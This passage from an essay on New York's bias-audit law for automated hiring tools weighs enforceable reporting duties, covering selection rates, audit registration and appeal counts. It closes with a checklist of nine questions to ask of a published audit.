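Defenders of a law like New York's can cite the Comptroller's audit. The rule lists what an employer must calculate and post, so state officials could recheck 32 companies and find problems the city had missed. Nobody could have checked whether those companies treated applicants with respect, at least not in a way that would survive a legal challenge.

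The experience in New York supports this defence more than it may seem to. The largest gap in the law concerns which tools "substantially assist" a decision, where employers have the most discretion. Wright and colleagues would close it by covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. They also suggest a minimum impact ratio, even if the number is "fundamentally arbitrary and blunt". A minimum would be easy to enforce, but it would strengthen the incentive to select people by race that the federal government objects to.

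They credit the law with making some employers measure their tools and discuss whether they need them. No one knows whether applicants benefit, because employers who give up a tool go back to human reviewers, and nobody has to publish those reviewers' selection rates.

A narrow legal duty can cover more than a ratio. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that old audits stay available. They also recommend that auditors report results for people whose race or sex is unknown, and name those responsible for acting on the findings. An inspector could check each of these as easily as a selection rate. The same is true of a written reason for choosing the target, or a count of how many applicants appealed and how many succeeded.

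### Questions for a published audit

1. Do the figures cover this employer's applicants for this job, or a pool of employers and jobs?
2. Did real people produce the data?
3. How many applicants have no recorded race or sex, and how often did the tool select them?
4. Which groups did the auditor leave out, and how many people are in the group with the highest rate?
5. Does the audit use the same cut-off score as the employer?
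6. What evidence is there that the score predicts performance in this job, and did anyone look for an equally good tool with a smaller gap?
7. Who decided what the tool should predict, and who chose and paid the auditor?
8. Can a rejected applicant get a reason and have a person reconsider the decision?
9. What did the employer change after the last audit?
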